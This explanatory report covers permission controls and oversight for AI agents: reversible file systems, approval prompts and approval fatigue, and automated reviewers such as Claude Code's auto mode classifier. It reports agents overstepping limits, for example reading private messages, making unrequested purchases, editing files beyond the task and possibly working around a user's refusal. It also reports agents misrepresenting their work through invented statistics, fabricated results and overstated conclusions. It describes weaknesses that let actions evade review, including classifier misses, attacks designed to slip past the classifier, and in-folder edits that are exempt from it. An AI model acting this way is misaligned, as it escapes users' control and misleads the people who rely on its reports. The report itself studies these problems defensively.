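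YoloFS, the researchers' system for Linux, makes mistakes reversible instead of blocking most actions in advance. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier version. It asks the user before the agent opens sensitive locations, because reading a password cannot be undone.

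The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the changes for a normal part of the job, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a reviewer facing hundreds of changed files might do worse.

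This approach would suit the manager's reports and notes, since she could review the changed files before accepting them. It wouldn't help with a Slack message, which her colleagues may read before she can delete it.

### Wirken

Wirken is an open-source program that sits between an agent and messaging services such as Slack, WhatsApp and Teams. According to Help Net Security's *Wirken*, the program is designed to limit what an agent can reach, on the assumption that an attacker can take over any agent.

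Wirken keeps passwords and keys in an encrypted store and adds them only when it contacts a service, so the model never receives them. Shell commands run in a temporary container with no network access, and if the container isn't available, Wirken doesn't run them. Reads need no approval. Most changes need approval only the first time, but deleting, installing software or touching credentials needs it every time. Wirken writes each action to a signed log before carrying it out.

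If the model never sees a key, the agent can't reveal it, but the agent can still misuse the service that the key opens. For example, if Wirken lets the agent send email, text written by a stranger might cause the agent to send the price list.

Wirken's protections also have gaps. The container has no network access, but MCP servers and the software that contacts the model make their own connections. Wirken flags text that looks like prompt injection but still lets it through. If a user turns the sandbox off, commands run without a container and Wirken only gives a warning at startup. An attacker who can rewrite both the log and its key can hide what happened, and deleting Wirken's data folder destroys the log.

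In a shared channel, one person's approval of certain actions covers everyone until it expires. If the manager approved such an action in `#sales`, a new colleague could have the agent repeat it that afternoon without further approval.

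## Do people and automated reviewers catch bad actions at the approval prompt?

Permissions can't settle every case in advance. The sales manager wants her agent to post to Slack, so she can't take the Slack tool away, but whether a particular message should go out depends on its content and who will read it. With an approval prompt, she makes that decision herself. Some harnesses now have a second model make it instead. Either kind of review prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects harmful actions.

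### Yan's experiment

Yan compared ways of making these decisions in a preregistered experiment, recording her hypotheses and planned analysis before she collected the main data. In August 2026 she recruited American adults online who did not work in the software industry, and 113 remained after she applied her exclusion rules. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

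The day consisted of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to do things nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action in advance, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and opening private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.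 All three groups read the same plain descriptions of the actions, which gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Approval for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on prompts and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even the most protective arrangement let through four in ten of the actions that nobody had asked for. Participants rarely blocked necessary actions. Those who had to approve each action let 94.1% of the necessary ones run, compared with 96.9% for those with automated review, and the figure was also high under standing rules.

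Yan found that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish that standing rules are worse than automated review.

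### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10, so most rules left the decision to the approval prompt. The 35 participants faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

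The problem is clearest with private information. The assistant's only two actions in this category were reading bank transactions and reading private messages, and neither was necessary. A "never" rule would have stopped both without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked. That was reasonable, since they couldn't know in advance what would come up that day. At the prompt, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read the bank transactions and 17 let it read the messages.

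The participants who set rules allowed 67% of the overreach that reached a prompt, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action and 46% in the group with automated review, neither of which had rules. Part of the gap arises because participants whose rule was "never" got no prompt and so weren't counted. But the group with rules also blocked the smallest share of overreach overall, even with those strict rules included. Perhaps setting a rule makes people feel that the risk is under control, but Yan's data can't confirm that, and she doesn't claim to know the reason.

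Participants' impressions did not reflect these results. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable differences between them. In a questionnaire before the task, people in the rules group had said that certain actions should never happen, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that later came up as prompts.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The study was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. People might check requests more carefully when their own bank account is involved, or less carefully after a month of similar requests.

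Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more people into only the rules group because it had ended up smaller. When she repeated the analysis on the 94 people from the first round, the gap between rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points. The late recruits therefore don't seem to have created the gap, though only 16 of those 94 people had set rules.

The label "overreach" also covers actions that a user might welcome. One of the seven overreaching actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the per-action group allowed it. Excluding the call, that group still approved 32% of overreaching actions, down from 40%.

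The 53.9% result for automated review measures how well people answered ten prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 had sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so none could run unless a person allowed it. A reviewer that missed some of these actions would have lowered the share blocked. If it had let 17% of them through, for example, the share would have dropped to about 45% (0.83 × 53.9%).

People in that group had fewer prompts and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the per-action group, but they didn't block more. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone out, so fatigue can't be the main reason people approved so much overreach. The actions they approved sounded helpful and were described honestly.

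### Approval fatigue

In real work, users face repeated approval requests, which can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to examine each request less closely as the number of requests grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, name this fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking users to confirm each action. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause the fatigue deliberately, or to show tired reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

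A harness that asks for approval more often can be less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues this with a mathematical model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In that model, asking about only some actions is safer than asking about all of them. Because the results come from a model rather than from observing people, they show that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in an office.

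Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures alone don't prove that people click without reading, though they are often quoted as proof, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of proposed actions if 97% of them were fine.

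In the same data, users reject Claude Code's plan for a whole task 39% of the time. Plans may need correcting more often than single commands do, but people who approve commands with little scrutiny are evidently willing to reject a proposal they can judge.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

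Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, although testers whose sessions ran that long may have differed from the others in other ways. Fatigue accounts for only part of the failure, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on.

The decline is steep enough to support Turan's argument. Suppose an agent will attempt ten dangerous actions during a project. One harness requires approval for only 20 actions, including six of the dangerous ones. If the user catches 17% of those six, she stops about one. Another harness requires approval for 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones. If she catches 5% of those ten, she stops about one every two projects.

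Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when they had to decide on every action. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two tasks were very different. Yan told people that their job was to supervise the assistant, described each action in ordinary words, and included overreach in seven of the 18 actions. The testers were busy with coding work in an environment that wasn't theirs, and each had one bad command to catch among many routine ones. An office user would probably perform somewhere in between, and closer to the testers on a busy day. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people are poor reviewers, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing human reviewers.

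Many users avoid approval prompts, so a harness that asks too often may end up with its prompts turned off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of the active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules cover a whole programming language, which permits nearly anything.

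### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns held. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people often don't notice such habits or don't like to admit them.

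About 77% of practitioners look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on dangerous requests looking unusual. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, tested the result and shipped it without reading anything.

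Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals does not necessarily mean that the user trusts the agent, since it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. This matters for harnesses that learn from past answers. If the manager has clicked "allow" on 40 Slack posts because she was in a hurry each time, software that treats those clicks as her settled preference will stop asking her to approve such posts.

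The interviews also show that refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user meant to forbid. One practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, and it then stopped asking and kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. A user who refuses may want to block only that command or any attempt at the action, but the usual prompt has only one button for both.

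Some unwanted actions never trigger an approval prompt, because agents can exceed the task while staying within their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness had no rule against these actions in either case. Similarly, an office agent asked to update Hartmann's notes could also change three other customers' notes in the same writable folder.

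These are self-reports from volunteers who all work in software, and more than half of the survey respondents work in Sweden or Brazil. Although 98% said they were more comfortable granting read-only access, 59% said they would never let an agent access their email or other personal information. This matters for anyone planning an office agent, because much of a customer brief comes from those sources.

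### Prompts that don't show the effect

Even an attentive person can judge only what is on the screen. In their study of file damage, Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a program. If one of the project's outside packages is malicious, the same command can read the user's private key and change their shell settings. The prompt still shows only `cargo build`, so neither slower reading nor more expertise would help.

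Prompts can also obscure a simple action. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder, it requested approval for a shell script that began by testing whether the file existed. Someone who could easily have judged a plain request to change the word would have had to read code instead.

Better descriptions would help here, but Yan's results suggest the benefit would be limited. Her prompts said in plain English that the assistant was asking to read the user's private messages, and at least a third of each group agreed.

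### Sorting tools with a model

Models don't get tired, so they are an obvious choice for reviewing an agent's actions. A model can sort tools by what they can do. This lets a rule such as "never delete anything" apply to every tool, whatever its name. In a program Yan built, Claude Sonnet 5 reads a new tool's name, description and inputs when the user connects it, and labels its possible effects. The program stores the labels and uses them to apply the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool.

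A test of the program simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of the tools the rule didn't cover. Having it send uncertain cases to the user reduced misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

Asking the user about uncertain cases did so little because the model was seldom uncertain. Only three of the 120 test tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the model was confident in most of its errors. This reviewer has the same problem of poor discrimination as the agents. Sending a case to the user also doesn't stop a bad action unless the user rejects it.

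Yan also had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. The labels for ten clear tools never changed. The program stores the model's answer, so whether a "never" rule covers an ambiguous tool could depend on which answer it happened to store.

Yan chose many of the 120 tools because they were hard, so the error rates would probably be lower on an ordinary collection. But she didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Her program assesses each tool once, not each call, so it treats a Slack message to a colleague the same as one to a customer. She concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

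### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Other systems review each action just before it runs. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says it began as a preview in March 2026 and became generally available in July. It became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

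Auto mode runs many tool calls without review, including file reads, edits to files inside the project folder, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has set. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script. All other calls go to a classifier, a model whose only task is to allow or block them. These include shell commands, calls to outside services, and web requests. OpenWorker treats web requests as reads and runs them without asking for approval.

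The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they could contain hostile web pages or emails. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

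When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. It usually finds one or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
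| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the false alarms, which makes the system bearable to use, but it also lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on very few cases. If the classifier missed nine of 52, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

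The share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be false alarms. These would be a nuisance if each one stopped the work, but the agent usually tries something else.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, which is the inference that Salerno and colleagues warn against.

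### Tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of tasks whose wording deliberately leaves unclear how far the agent may go. The result most relevant to office work is that every unsafe edit inside the project folder went through, because auto mode exempts such edits from its classifier. In all, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were edits inside the folder, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Agents had used file edits to do what the designers expected them to attempt through the shell.

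These tests date from April. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but it still can't catch edits that aren't sent to it. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them through version control, which records every change and can reverse it. A folder of customer notes often has no such record. If an agent with the same exemption replaced this year's contract value with last year's, no reviewer would check the change, and this year's figure might be lost.

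Anthropic's later figures are more favourable. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the paid testers also reviewed, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so using both reviewers on every command would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

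Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

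Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so the models themselves account for nearly all of this resistance. In the same test, OpenAI's automated reviewer made a clearer difference for a more vulnerable model, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

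Outsiders can check little of this. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, wrote that he would love to believe the prompt-injection result but wants more independent confirmation. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, could test auto mode only from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released the source. In its tests, auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message asked for. This fits a design that treats the user's words as authorisation, and it means auto mode may offer little protection against a request the user shouldn't have made.

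### Block the action or ask the user?

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, a reviewer for Codex that is more open because its code is public. Most of an agent's actions run inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only those that need to go outside it. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and the agent found another way in four of those seven cases. A person was interrupted only three times, compared with 720 times under manual approval.

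This reviewer approves 99% of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users, but it also refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach in OpenAI's tests. The main arguments for automated review are steady attention and far fewer prompts. The comparison with Anthropic's testers suggests that automated review can do much better than a distracted person, but it doesn't show that it can do better than a careful one. Anthropic says that someone who examines every action may be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

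An automated reviewer's effect depends on what happens after it flags an action. Yan's reviewer caught every instance of overreach and passed each one to a person, who allowed 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Claude Code blocks first and leaves the agent to ask the user or find another way to get the same result, which is often possible in programming. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks a message the manager needs in `#sales`, the agent has no other acceptable way to reach her colleagues, so the message waits until she deals with it.

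An automated reviewer is also less predictable than a permission rule. Even after reading the reviewer's instructions, the manager can't know how it will judge a future message. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They add that the reviewer never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

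Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that no model could take over these decisions, partly because none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The spread of auto mode has weakened that argument. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on industry practice, is that only the user knows some of the facts that make an action right or wrong, and even a more capable reviewer can't infer them. If the manager has promised Hartmann to keep its new prices from the wider sales team until Friday, and has told nobody else, posting them to `#sales` on Wednesday would look proper to any model. To prevent that, she would have to mention the promise in her request or answer the prompt herself.

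## Which errors in research and document work does an approval prompt miss?

A reviewer could judge every proposed action correctly and still end up with a wrong report. Suppose the sales manager asks her agent for a report comparing Hartmann with three competitors. The agent finds a trade magazine article that forecasts 12% growth for Hartmann this year, but writes that Hartmann grew by 12% last year. It links to the article and requests approval to save the report in the customer folder. The manager is right to approve this, since she asked for a report, the folder is the correct one, and a draft saved there harms nobody, but the sentence about growth is still wrong.

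An approval prompt settles whether an action may run, but the manager needs different information to judge whether the work is correct. Knowing what the agent will write, where, and whether she asked for it is enough to decide on the save. She needs the article to check the growth figure. Reading the full report wouldn't help her much, because nothing in the sentence with the figure looks wrong. Conversely, an agent can prepare an accurate report and then try to post it to a channel that a competitor can read.

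An automated reviewer may miss these errors too. Claude Code's classifier never receives tool results, so it can't compare a report with the pages the agent read.

| Stage | Typical error | Example in the Hartmann report | What the manager needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Misread request | Compares product ranges when she wanted prices | A clear idea of what she wanted |
| Search | Missed or weak sources | Relies on a press release and misses the annual accounts | Knowledge of what else exists |
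| Citation | Source doesn't support the claim | Presents a forecast as a result | The cited article |
| Calculation | Wrong inputs or method | Adds a three-year contract to annual ones | The figures and how the agent combined them |
| Editing | Unrequested change | Alters a price while reordering a table | The earlier version |
| Conclusion | Goes beyond the evidence | Calls Hartmann the market leader after looking at four companies | The evidence as a whole |

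### The wrong question or the wrong search

An agent that misreads the request can do every later step well and still deliver something useless. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists misunderstood requirements as a separate category of research agent failure.

Choosing a poor search direction can do similar damage. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, about 78% of failed runs went wrong when the agent chose its search direction. On GAIA the figure was about 6%, and more failures came later, when the agent combined its findings. The Hartmann report could fail at either stage, since the agent has to find facts about private companies and then combine them.

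OpenWorker runs searches without asking for approval, so nothing prompts the manager to correct their direction. The finished report lists only what the agent found, so it doesn't show what a misdirected search missed.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Most of the available measurements concern citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports using web search, then used a model to judge whether the cited pages supported the facts in each sentence. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A manager who clicked a few links would find relevant pages and could easily conclude that the report was sound.

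The test is strict because it counts a claim as a failure if the judge is uncertain. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the test also checks that source against every uncited sentence before it. The published success rates seem to be based on about 30 queries per model rather than the study's full set of 130, so small differences between models mean little.

A long list of references does not show that a report is accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained as good as before. Agents that search more may also attempt more specific claims, which would explain part of the drop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) suggests another cause, since it found that too much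 text becomes the main problem in long research reports.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems on 20 research questions. Nvidia's AI-Q gave a supporting citation for 58.7% of the sentences that needed one, MS-Agent for 28.5% and TrajectoryKit for 7.1%.

A sentence that fails this test may still be true and only lack a citation. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's own material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, and the agent repeatedly cited sources for precise statistics it had invented. TrajectoryKit runs on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that someone might run locally for privacy. Even so, its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality.

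Each system divides the work among several agents, so a fact may pass through two or three summaries before it reaches the report. Summaries of a single document were mostly accurate, with mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. The AI-Q agent that combines several documents into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences. These figures are approximate because the model that judged the sentences agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50.

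Other studies give much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The gap depends partly on what each study counts. In a further test by Hirsch and colleagues, 88% of AI-Q's citations supported the sentence they accompanied, but that figure leaves out claims with no citation. Only 65% of the sentences that needed support had it.

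Some of these errors are much easier to find than others. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim about counting bus passengers on video with a dead link, which a reader would discover by clicking it. In another report, OpenAI's Deep Research made a claim about a researcher who had published on the topic, but the references didn't include the paper. A reader would have to go through the references to notice the omission, and someone who knew the researcher's work might see no reason to check.

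### Calculations and other work behind the report

If the agent adds the value of Hartmann's three-year contract to the values of two annual ones, a script that checks the addition will find no error. The mistake is combining amounts that cover different periods, and the report may show only the total.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of harness and model on 100 scientific research tasks and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Many weren't visible in the final report. An agent might claim a result that its code didn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never used.

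Fei and colleagues also tested how much a reviewer gains from seeing the underlying files. On 50 runs, a model that received only the transcript found 64% of the failures experts had recorded. A judge that could open the code, data and logs, and run the code, found 81%. This judge also followed a detailed rubric, so the files may not explain the whole difference. The model with only the transcript still had more information than a manager who reads only the finished report.

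### Documents that change without anyone asking

Models can also introduce errors into a correct document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on 52 kinds of document, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. They paired each edit with its reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then a fresh session merges them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers didn't need to write a correct answer for each edit.

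They chained ten of these pairs, making 20 edits in all, and scored how much of the original content survived. The scoring compares meaning rather than wording, so in a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g doesn't.

| Model | Content score after 2 edits | Content score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
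| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.1% | 19.2% | 93% |

Occasional severe errors, defined as pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points, caused about 80% of the total damage. Many other edits were nearly perfect, so a manager who checked the first few and found nothing wrong would have little warning of a later one that garbled a section. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, and a changed price is harder to spot than a missing paragraph.

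Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly. Models preserved longer documents less well. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments that models process) and 60% on documents of about 10,000. File tools and the ability to run code didn't help, at least in the researchers' basic harness, where GPT-5.4's score dropped from 71.5% to 68.3% with them.

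Losses in an office would probably be smaller than in the benchmark, where tasks restructured whole documents, nobody checked the work between edits, and a mistake in reversing an edit counted as much as one in making it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that commercial systems can reduce such damage with extra checks. Newer models may also do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

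Office files also have parts that a reader can't see. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often make plausible local edits but damage formulas, validation rules or other parts of the file's structure. If an agent replaces a formula with the number it currently produces, the spreadsheet looks the same, but that number will no longer update when someone changes a price it depends on.

More approval prompts wouldn't reliably prevent these errors. The manager asked for each edit, so she has good reason to allow it, and a prompt that names only the file won't show her which other lines changed.

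### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

An agent can collect the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. For *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), two annotators compared failed research runs with human solutions. They found that agents often concluded too early, misinterpreted what they had read or made overconfident claims, even when they had the information they needed.

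*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied two much longer projects. Each took its central question from a machine-learning paper that was not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has shifted away from the data it was built on. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days in OpenClaw, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

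The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The original authors rejected both papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the lower-scoring paper, the agent drew a conclusion much stronger than its evidence supported. After its early attempts at a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had similarly objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the experiments. They also stopped with more than half of their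 model budget unspent.

Approval prompts could have prevented very few of these errors, because running an experiment or saving a draft was a legitimate part of the task. In one run, an agent put an access token in its code repository, which an attentive reviewer might have stopped. In five cases a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check, caught all five.

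The two cases show that an agent can complete every practical step of a long project and still fail to answer the question, but they are too few to establish how often this happens. With no successes in two attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 78%, because an agent with that rate would fail both attempts about 5% of the time (0.22²).

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the overstated negative result. Acceptance at a leading conference is a much higher standard than a customer report must meet. The choice of model and harness is a less likely explanation, because many of the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

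### How long checking takes

A manager who receives only the finished report has few clues to its errors. Language models write fluently whether or not their sources support what they say, and the manager hasn't read those sources because the agent was meant to save that time. The agent's stated confidence is little help, because it was a poor guide to which answers were right on GAIA.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that checking can take nearly as much thought as doing the work. To judge whether a statistical analysis suits the data, for example, a reviewer needs the same knowledge as the person who chose it. The few measurements available suggest this is true of only some work.

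The human annotators in Hirsch and colleagues' study took about 10 minutes per sentence. At that rate, a report with 40 sentences that need citations would take almost seven hours to check. The annotators had a harder job than the manager would, because they had to compare each sentence with everything the agent had received and classify the type of error. But even if she needed only two minutes per sentence, checking the same report would take her 80 minutes, still a large part of the time she hoped to save.

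In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people who used AI as an aid within their own work were 24.3% faster than people who worked without it, while those who handed it the whole process were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results. Less expert workers were more likely to hand over everything, so inexperience may also have contributed to the slowdown. The study used 2025 tools, and better output should need fewer corrections.

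Checking a result can take much less work than producing it. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted solution to a mathematical problem that had been open for nearly 15 years. The researchers found the review extremely tedious, but far less work than producing the proof from scratch. A customer report can be harder to check because its evidence is scattered across emails, files and websites, whereas a proof sets out its reasoning for an expert to follow.

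The manager could also start to check less after a long run of harmless saves, even though these show only that the files went to the right folder. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of such misplaced trust on simulated reviewers, apparently language models given a reviewer's instructions. The true error rate was 30%. When the reviewers knew this, all 40 looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

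The errors were not hard to recognise, since every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. People may respond differently from simulated reviewers, but the study shows how skipping checks can take more time than it saves. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later work (0.225 × 600), assuming, as the study did, that each wrong figure would lead to 600 minutes of later work.

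## Can tighter permissions or more approvals make up for a weaker model?

The sales manager might use a weaker model because she needs to keep Hartmann's contracts on her own computer, which rules out the strongest commercial models, or because she wants to spend less. She could try to compensate by giving the agent fewer tools or approving more of its actions herself. This can prevent a lot of harm, but it does much less to make a report correct.

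### A rough calculation

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the harm. It is an illustration, not a published result.

Harmful actions per job = N × q × r × m

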